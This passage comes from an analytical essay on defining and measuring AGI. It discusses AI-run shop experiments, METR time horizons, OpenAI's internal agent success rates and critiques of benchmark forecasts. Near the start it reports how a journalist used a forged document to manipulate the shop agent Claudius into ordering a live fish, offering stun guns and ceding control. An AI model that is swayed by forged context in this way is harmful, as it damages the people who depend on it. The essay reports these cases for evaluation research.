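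Claudius had more trouble when it served journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Blockworks, one of them gave it a document purporting to prove that its business existed to bring fun to the newsroom. Claudius ordered a live fish, offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes, and agreed to let a journalist replace the AI agent that acted as its chief executive. Its profits collapsed. Anthropic suggested that Claudius might have filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. That may be part of the explanation, but in the first Vending-Bench results Backlund and Petersson had found no clear link between failures and a full context window. Vending-Bench's simulated customers also didn't forge documents. An agent that does well in a simulation may still be too easy to cheat to stay in business for long.

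### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' most ambitious experiment is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, internet access and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the products, set prices, hired contractors and held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off.

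The AI-run shop had probably lost about $38,000 after four months and had about $62,000 left, although some news outlets reported $62,000 as the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on a *New York Times* report, describes the shop as "down $62,000" after four months. 虎嗅网 repeats the figure and adds that the shop fell behind on its rent. However, NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, drawing on *Time* magazine, reports that the balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. A reporter who visited in September, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), put the balance at $60,000. Both balances are consistent with the shop having about $62,000 left after four months.

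Even the smaller loss is hard to interpret. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost as much as the fall in the balance. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, sales must have covered nearly everything else, including wages. That is hard to believe, because the reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Andon Labs more likely paid some of the costs separately. The reporter also wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

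Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Rent takes half of that, leaving $250 for stock, staff and computing. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely from the start. The lack of a profit after five months isn't strong evidence against the AI, given the founders' doubts and how often new shops lose money at first.

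The kinds of mistake Luna made are more informative. In its first weeks, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and the shop closed for three days because Luna hadn't scheduled anyone to work, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through a payment app where Luna had no account, much as Claudius had invented an account.

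Luna's best-known mistake involved an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training without taking formal action (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs titled its post about the episode "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

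Ability tests already cover some of these failures. A manager that can't find its own attendance policy has the sort of problem that the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues are meant to detect. But their battery doesn't test whether a system can refuse a reasonable-sounding request when agreeing would close the shop. Luna and Claudius both had trouble saying no, and it took real employees and customers to show how expensive this can be. This is good evidence that an open environment exposes weaknesses that test designers overlook.

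The shop is much less useful as a test of whether an AI can survive alone, because Luna had a lot of help. Andon Labs signed the lease, handled difficult tasks such as permits, and formally employed the staff. According to Moneywise, its team also approves significant purchases. Software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. The shop's employees help too. One of them told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Another told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store."

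Luna was also not a single system throughout. Different accounts name Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 as the model behind it at different times. Replacing the model makes sense for a company that wants the shop to succeed, but it means that the shop's results don't belong to any one of them. (Andon Labs did replay the dismissal with seven leading models, and says that most would have done the same.)

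The publicity also makes the results harder to interpret. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's first two weeks, acknowledges that novelty brings people in once. Some sales therefore depend on the manager being an AI, and an ordinary shop with the same stock might have sold less. At the *Wall Street Journal* the effect was the opposite, because the journalists knew they were dealing with an AI and tried to outwit it.

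At the average rate of the first five months, the remaining money would last about eight more months, but the founders plan to run the experiment for the full three-year lease. If they add money when the budget runs out, the shop's survival will depend on their patience rather than Luna's decisions. A survival test needs a rule, set in advance, that ends the run when the money is gone.

### Bacteria, luck and starting capital

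Plenty of things survive without being intelligent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) points out that cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 3 billion years and that horseshoe crabs have changed little in over 450 million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz also argues that mass extinctions haven't favoured intelligent species. A human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, which is wasteful in a stable environment where simple habits work. Klotz is questioning whether general intelligence is valuable, but these facts also count against using survival as a test for it. The same objection applies to survival in business, since an ordinary vending machine with no AI can make a profit for decades.

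The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair because it sets a group of related species against a single one. A better reply is that survival criteria limit the number of failures, while bacteria survive by failing in enormous numbers. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but one in a hundred million bacteria, and the survivor happens to carry a protective mutation. Its descendants soon replace the dead, so the species passes in Zhan and colleagues' thought experiment. But it needed nearly a hundred million failures, so it scores extremely badly, far below a doctor who finds the right treatment on the second attempt.

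The other reply is that bacteria and horseshoe crabs succeed in conditions that suit them, whereas general intelligence should help most when conditions change. People left the African savannah and settled in deserts, tundra and remote islands by using clothes, boats and crops rather than evolving new bodies. Klotz cites evidence that the benefit isn't limited to humans, since bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. On this view, a survival test shows generality only if the system has to survive in many different environments, including some it wasn't designed for, so running one profitable shop would not be enough.

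Andon Labs has started to vary the environment by opening a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, also mentions that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Even a person who had never worked in a café would probably check the kitchen before ordering food.

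Luck is a more serious problem for tests that use money. An agent that knows nothing about retail could turn $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten by staking everything on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake. Suleyman's test requires real sales, but an agent that spends its entire budget on one fashionable product is taking a similar gamble. If ten developers each took a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one would succeed and could announce that its model had passed.

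Starting capital matters just as much. Two identical agents that gained $1,000 in 52% of weeks and lost $1,000 in the other 48% would both make money on average. But an agent that started with $5,000 would have about a 67% chance of eventually going bankrupt, compared with about 2% for one that started with $50,000. An observer who saw only which business survived would learn more about their budgets than about the agents. Starting capital also affects whether people's businesses survive, and we don't conclude from a bankruptcy that the owner lacked general intelligence.

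Defenders of the criterion can answer both points by running the test many times under equal conditions. A reckless agent that passes once in ten attempts would pass three in a row only once in a thousand. If every agent starts with the same sum, and human managers run similar shops on the same terms, differences in capital disappear and the results have a comparison group. Evaluators should also count the hours of human help that both agents and managers receive, since managers also rely on advice and staff.

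The difficulty is the cost. Twenty shops like Andon Market would need $2 million in budgets and another $5.4 million in rent over three years, before paying for staff or computing. Simulations are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, but their designers have to write the simulated customers, so an agent meets only the kinds of trouble they imagined. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering a limited preview of Pion, a platform where other people can hand a business over to AI agents, partly to collect results from many more real businesses than it could run itself. But the owners will choose which businesses to hand over and how much money to put in, so comparisons between the businesses will need to account carefully for both.

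## Whether AGI is a property of a system or of its effects

If Andon Market's landlord halved the rent, the shop's money would last longer, but Luna would not be running it any better. A system's results always depend partly on its surroundings, so some researchers want to judge AGI by ability alone. Others reply that an ability is only a conjecture until someone has seen the system use it.

### Ability that nobody uses

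Morris and colleagues consider defining AGI as a system that *has replaced* a certain amount of human work, or as one that *could*. They choose the second definition because laws, ethical objections and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. For example, a government might forbid AI to prescribe medicine, or a developer might judge a model too dangerous to release. Sarma and colleagues add that a company could have a system at the level of AGI for some time before anyone else gets access. If the definition required actual replacement, an unchanged system could eventually become AGI because a ban was lifted.

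We already think about people this way. A surgeon who moves abroad and has to wait a year for a licence still knows how to operate.

Safety is another reason to separate ability from use. Morris and colleagues lean towards testing for dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, in a sealed environment. A definition that required real-world use would rule out such tests as evidence. Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from a tool a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. A system could therefore be AGI even if its owners decided to use it only as a tool.

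A tester who asks what a system could do also has to specify who is using it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it draws better than most people, but they suggest that it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best work.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's o3 model, argues instead that outperforming people at most economically valuable work is "a property of the state of the world". Whether AI does so depends on the law and on how companies build products around it, train their staff and reorganise. On this view, it is a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. The essay gives the example of a medical researcher, who has to run experiments on patients. It argues that society shouldn't let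 an AI system do that by itself, so no AI system can do the whole job, whatever its abilities.

The example is weaker than it looks because it shows only that the system isn't allowed to do the job, which is also true of the surgeon without a licence.

The essay's better argument is that no laboratory can imitate a workplace convincingly enough to show whether AI could do the work, so nobody will know until AI is in use everywhere. The forged document that fooled Claudius supports this, since no simulated customer in Vending-Bench tried anything like it.

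Requiring use "everywhere" is too strict, though. Regulators approve a medicine after trials on some thousands of patients, before millions take it. Similarly, a few hundred firms could each give a system to some of their offices and compare the results with those of their other offices. This would test the system in real use, and it would fit Morris and colleagues' demand for a demonstration on realistic tasks. A good result would be strong evidence of ability, but a poor one would be harder to interpret because the firms might not yet have learned to organise their work around the system.

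The essay concludes that people can only recognise AGI in retrospect, which makes a declaration useless for planning, but it doesn't propose effects as a better test. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and whose consequences followed almost at once.

### The same system at $60 and at $6

Suppose a system handles insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk and is equally good at most other office work. The computing needed to do an hour of a clerk's work costs $60. Clerks earn $40 an hour, so no insurer buys the system. Then the computing cost falls to $6 and insurers begin to replace their clerks, though the system is no more capable than before. Someone who judges by human-level ability would have called it AGI at $60, while someone who judges by economic impact would have waited until the price fell. In a country where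 clerks earn $5 an hour, the system would still not meet the economic test, because clerks there cost less than it does.

A defender of the economic criterion could point out that cost depends partly on the system itself. The amount of computing the system needs for each claim is a fact about the system, and a version that needs a tenth as much is better in that respect. Only the price of that computing is external. Evaluators could report the amount and the price separately, so that a fall in chip prices wouldn't look like a gain in ability.

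The example depends on the difference between *feasibility*, whether a system could do a job, and *adoption*, whether employers use it for that job. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), a political economy paper, models feasibility as a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI takes over. In the model, adoption rises gradually towards that ceiling, and firms have a reason to speed it up once replacing workers costs no more than paying their wages.

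In a hypothetical case where a system can do 60% of tasks and firms close a fifth of the remaining gap each year, adoption is 12% after one year, 40% after five and 54% after ten. An economist who looked only at adoption after the first year would think the system could do a fifth of what it can. If firms close only a twentieth of the gap each year, adoption is 24% after ten years. *AGI is not a milestone* predicts adoption closer to the slow case, because electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread.

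Even $6 an hour may not be cheap enough, because somebody has to check the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) distinguish the cost of automating a task, which falls with the price of computing, from the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. If a specialist who earns $80 an hour needs 30 minutes to check each hour's worth of claims, the total is $46, still more than a clerk costs. If checking takes 6 minutes, the total is $14. This may explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

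Catalini and colleagues conclude that the exact point of human parity is "economically and philosophically moot". They argue that human minds evolved to survive, whereas AI systems search and recombine recorded knowledge, so the two will be good at different things and nothing special happens when AI matches human ability. They are right about the *exact* point, because an insurer has no reason to care whether a system outperforms 49% or 51% of clerks.

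But parity matters somewhat even in their own model. How much checking a system needs depends on how often it makes mistakes and how predictable they are. Once its mistakes are as rare and predictable as an experienced clerk's, the insurer can check its work as lightly as the clerk's, and most of the extra cost disappears. An insurer would therefore want to know whether the system is as reliable as a person, even if it ignored every other comparison with people.

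In February 2026, Catalini and colleagues also predicted that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, which means by some point between February 2027 and February 2028. They didn't specify how much change would count. *AGI is not a milestone* predicts that a transformation will take decades, if it comes at all. The two works disagree almost completely about speed, yet both deny that a parity threshold matters much, so the speed of change can't by itself settle whether the threshold matters.

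### Impact without generality

A system can also have large economic effects without human-level ability. Besides earning profits, a narrow system can take over work without matching the people who did it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that cost and scale can be reason enough to replace a worker. For example, automated telephone menus can't calm an angry caller as a receptionist can, but companies accept worse service because the menus are much cheaper.

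Ability and effect can therefore combine in four ways.

| Situation | Matches people broadly? | Changes the economy? | Judged by parity | Judged by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general system does most office work for $6 an hour | Yes | Yes | AGI | AGI |
| The same system costs $60 an hour, or the law forbids its use | Yes | No | AGI | Not AGI |
| Thousands of narrow programs take over most office work | No | Yes | Not AGI | AGI, unless one system must do it all |
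| A chess program beats every human player | No | No | Not AGI | Not AGI |

The disagreements are all in the two middle rows. Economic impact may well come before parity with humans. Sarma and colleagues think narrow economic ability could emerge before general autonomy, and *AGI is not a milestone* predicts large effects long before AI resembles people in every respect, because its abilities are so uneven.

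How long a system can match human ability without having an economic impact depends on what limits its use. If the obstacle is price, and the price of the system's work halves every year, it falls from $60 to $40 in about seven months and to $6 in a little over three years. A legal ban, however, can last as long as voters want it to.

The table also shows that the distinction between ability and effects doesn't exactly match the one between cognitive and economic criteria. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The banned system qualifies if it only has to be capable of the work, as it does under Morris and colleagues' definition, but fails if it has to actually do the work.

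### What each criterion is good for

For practical purposes, it helps to separate trials of paid work from measures of the whole economy, since a trial can come years earlier.

| | Matching people on tests | Trials of paid work | Change in the whole economy | Survival on a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How early the signal comes | Before release | Before wide use | Possibly years after release | After months or years of running |
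| Cost of measuring | Moderate, mostly for good human samples | High | Low for the data, but tracing the cause is hard | Very high with real businesses |
| Ease of preparing for the test | High if the tasks are public | Moderate | Low | Low, except in simulations |
| Dependence on prices and law | Small | Moderate | Very large | Large |
| Reliance on a human standard | Very large | Large | Small | None in principle |
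| What it misses | Work that nobody assigns, and rare disasters | Unpaid work, and gains from reorganising a firm | Able systems that are banned or expensive | Skills that the business never needs |

Economic statistics are the hardest of these measures to prepare for, but they can still be wrong. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms may find it profitable to skip checking work, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk. Recorded output would then rise while faulty work went unnoticed, and some of that work could count as evidence of AGI under an impact threshold.

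Tests of ability are clearly the best choice for early warning, and they needn't wait for generality if a narrower ability is already dangerous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a definition can reasonably tolerate false alarms if it is meant to trigger protective measures, but not if it is meant to deliver a public verdict. If an alarm leads a developer to add a month of extra security, several false ones may be acceptable for the sake of catching a real one.

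Governments need adoption figures for labour policy, because people lose their jobs to systems that employers use. But a government that waits for those figures may act too late. In the faster of the invented cases above, adoption reaches 12% after a year. If the government then starts a three-year retraining scheme, adoption will be about 35% by the time the first workers finish. The government could have identified the occupations at risk earlier from trials of paid work, then used adoption figures to decide how fast to expand the scheme.

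Prices and wages are of little use to a scientist comparing machine abilities with the human mind. Ability profiles and measures of learning are more informative and, unlike a fall in profits, can show why a system fails. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their ability profiles don't directly predict automation.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, tries to compare definitions systematically. Aguilera Briones rates each one high, partial or low on five criteria to judge how well it could support a public verdict on whether a system is AGI.

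| Kind of definition | Has a clear test | Requires breadth | States the role of autonomy | Has a clear standard | Stays comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Battery of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
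| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusal to define AGI | Low | – | – | – | – |

The charter gets a partial mark for its test because feasibility is hard to establish without deployment, a problem that *AGI is not a milestone* also raises. It also gets a partial mark for autonomy because it calls for "highly autonomous" systems without saying how to verify this. ARC-AGI loses marks for stability because scores on one version can't be compared with scores on the next. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, since a total would hide these differences.

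The paper then applies the definitions to a strong claim, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the "better than people at many tasks" definition could support the claim, if the chosen tasks were broad enough. "Levels of AGI", the ability battery and ARC-AGI did not support it, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI had replaced labour on a large scale. The systems have changed a great deal since then, so these verdicts are out of date.

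Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks, and acknowledges that nobody else has tried the scoring. Another scorer could reasonably disagree. The ability battery gets a high mark for its test, though it has no fixed set of questions and two graders can reach different totals. It also gets a high mark for its standard, though some of its passing scores are well above what most educated adults would achieve. Aguilera Briones pieced together the weakest definition in the table from common arguments, so no particular person has defended its wording.

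The marks also depend on the purpose. A definition gets a high mark if independent people can apply it and reach the same answer, and a fixed test will nearly always meet that standard better than an open-ended question about the economy. According to the paper, a low mark means a definition is poorly suited to public verdicts, but doesn't indicate whether it describes intelligence correctly. So the marks are a reason to prefer tests of ability when somebody has to give a ruling, but they don't show that AGI is a property of the system.

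### Human-level at which tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that AGI cannot be a property of the system alone. People differ in education, culture and tools, and each person is good at the tasks that their surroundings have prepared them for. "Human-level" is therefore a sociological comparison and does not name a fixed property. Majumdar instead defines AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing and other resources.

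The definition has nine conditions, including learning from experience and knowing how likely one is to be right. The condition for breadth is

P(score on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here P is the probability for a task drawn at random from the chosen mix, θ is the required score, and δ is the share of failures that the definition allows. Suppose a tax program must get 95% of returns right, so δ is 5%, and it gets every return with foreign income wrong and all the others right. The same program passes with 98% in a farming town where 2% of clients have foreign income, but fails with 88% in a port where 12% do.

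Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with no stated task mix is undefined, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. The first conclusion is useful advice for anyone about to announce AGI. The second goes too far, because a forecaster can make the question definite by stating the tasks, the scoring and the budget. Many useful properties are relative in this way. For example, a dose of medicine that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a baby, so doctors specify which patient a dose is for.

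Some of the paper's mathematical claims also go further than its proofs. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the task mix can destroy a system's status as AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than δ. If a program makes no mistakes and the rule allows 5%, changing 4% of the tasks can't produce more than 4% failures, so the program still meets the condition for breadth. In the farming town, the share of clients with foreign income would have to rise by more than three percentage points. Only a program already at its limit can fail because of a tiny change. The robustness proof has a similar gap, since it counts any loss of performance as a violation, however few tasks are affected, even when the definition allows some loss.

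Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether it is AGI. This relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs in general and also implies that no program can find every bug in every other program, though programmers still find bugs. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition gives each system a limited budget. If the task set is a list of 500 tasks, an evaluator can run the system on all 500 and count the failures.

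## Why high test scores and completed work come apart

Testing a system on 500 tasks shows how often it fails at those tasks, but an employer wants to know how much finished work it will deliver. These can differ as much as the 2025 results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. One explanation is that current systems lack some ability that work requires and tests leave out. Another is that they have the ability, but employers have been slow to use it. Someone who believes slow adoption explains the whole gap can argue that AGI has already arrived and the economy is catching up.

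### How small errors ruin long jobs

If a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its jobs, or 37%. A system with an error rate of 0.1% finishes 90%. On a test of single steps, the two systems would score 99% and 99.9%, so a difference that looks trivial on the test more than doubles the number of finished jobs.

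Catching and fixing mistakes works as well as avoiding them. If the first system notices and fixes half of its errors, it finishes 61% of its jobs. If it fixes nine in ten, it does as well as the system that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Similarly, a bookkeeper who checks the accounts against the bank statement every month doesn't need to be unusually careful with each entry.

This arithmetic assumes that mistakes fall evenly across jobs. Suppose instead that the system misunderstands one client in ten, gets a tenth of the steps wrong for that client, and makes no mistakes for the other nine. Its error rate is still 1% per step, yet it finishes 90% of its jobs. An evaluator therefore can't predict a system's success on long jobs from its error rate on single steps, and has to test long jobs directly.

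### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which it calls their *time horizon*. To develop the measure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. This was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

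As METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits, a two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of human labour with a 50% success rate. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and the model usually works much faster than a person.

Most employers need a model to succeed more than half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate of λ per hour of human work, its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 80% when t is 0.22 ÷ λ and to 50% when t is 0.69 ÷ λ, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

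The difference grows if the model can't do some tasks no matter how short they are, perhaps because the request is ambiguous or a necessary tool is broken. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical model.

| Share of tasks the model can't do at any length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 10% | 8.5 hours | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 15% | 7.7 hours | 52 minutes |
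| 20% | 6.8 hours | None |

A few impossible tasks barely affect the 50% horizon but can reduce the 80% horizon to almost nothing. The problem is worse at higher success rates, since one broken task in 100 is enough to put a 99% success rate out of reach. This is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that such a measure would need many more tasks, most of them very short. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

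METR released its newest figures in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Presumably the working week is a 50% horizon, meaning that the models succeed at about half of tasks that long. On METR's earlier chart, the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

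These figures are imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The figures also depend on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026).

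*How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises, which developers were already training their models to do. The new suite has more long tasks, but METR estimated most of the human times instead of measuring them. This is understandable, because paying a specialist for a week or more per task would be expensive, but it makes a task length of "a working week" partly a guess.

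### Work that a computer can't mark

Developers have improved models' coding and mathematical abilities largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. The method works best when a computer can check the result. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can check, because marking by hand is slow. Developers can therefore train models most effectively on the kind of task that makes up most of the tests, and scores may rise faster than the ability to do other work.

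METR has some evidence that AI agents can score well on tests without producing finished work. In follow-up work, it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their results as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A program can pass every check and still be so badly organised that nobody would want to maintain it.

The November suite includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. But METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated the best designs "clearly below the bar", so a design can apparently reach the minimum standard and still not be worth using. Models also did worse than people at scoring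 philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. There are too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so forecasts of AI progress are based mainly on the tasks where models are strongest.

### What OpenAI's agents finish for its own staff

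In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to review requests that researchers had given to its coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An agent can therefore succeed by this measure without being able to work alone.

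In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gave estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but the success rates are still much lower than one would expect from METR's figures. A model that completes week-long tasks half the time should complete nearly all two- to four-hour tasks, rather than fewer than half of them.

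Slow adoption can't explain these failures, because the researchers had already handed over the tasks. They also used agents heavily. In October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in the spring.

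The accumulation of small errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks and make fatal mistakes at a constant rate, they should complete 0.46², or 21%, of six-hour tasks. They actually complete about 35% of the tasks in the longer group.

The kind of work matters more. Agents succeed at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but at 35% of requests to launch one. They do worst at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%) and building environments for training and evaluating models (29%). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

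These percentages are less clear evidence about human-level ability, because OpenAI gives no success rate for people. A new colleague given the same short message, with no chance to ask what it meant, would also fail sometimes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question was hypothetical and the sample small, but few people would answer that way about an assistant they considered useless. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best agents.

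OpenAI also warns that the success rates depend on which tasks its staff choose to delegate. The rates can rise without any gain in ability if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate only those tasks. They can also understate a gain if researchers give better agents harder work. Both probably happen, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

### Naam's case against the forecasts

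In November 2026, the author and investor Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart for its own staff. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

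Naam compares these with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the index. The predicted horizon is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam finds an even larger discrepancy, of more than 100 times, with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI develops extremely fast.

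The comparison is valuable because it uses work that somebody wanted done. However, much of the discrepancy may arise because the two sides of the comparison measure time differently. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours could take a researcher at OpenAI one hour. Naam acknowledges this and replies, correctly, that the discrepancies are much larger than tenfold. But allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce them from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold, which is still a real gap but not one that makes the benchmark worthless.

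Naam's choice of the 80% level also matters, because a small share of hopeless requests can shorten an 80% horizon drastically, as the table of invented horizons showed. His adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But its size depends on a judgment about how often the person or the tool was at fault. The predicted horizons are also uncertain, since an error of five points on the index would double or halve them.

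Naam's more important claim is that the real 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. A rough calculation suggests that this can be true even though OpenAI reported that success rates at least doubled between March and October. The calculation assumes that tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, and it fits OpenAI's four percentages with the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses.

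| Horizon estimated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.8 in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly, and its 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% estimates are uncertain because they lie far outside the range of two to eight hours, but the October estimate is close to Naam's 16 minutes.

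If this pattern is real, agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of short ones. An employer who checks every result would notice rapid progress, because agents now produce far more work that passes the check, while an employer who hoped to stop checking would notice very little. The same data therefore partly support both the forecasters' optimism and Naam's scepticism, but an employer could treat the agent as a replacement for a trusted colleague only after they had stopped checking its work.

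### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Success rates don't show what the failures look like. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives detailed examples in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In November 2026, before the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he gave it a series of difficult projects to find out whether it was AGI. By AGI he meant an AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on a computer.

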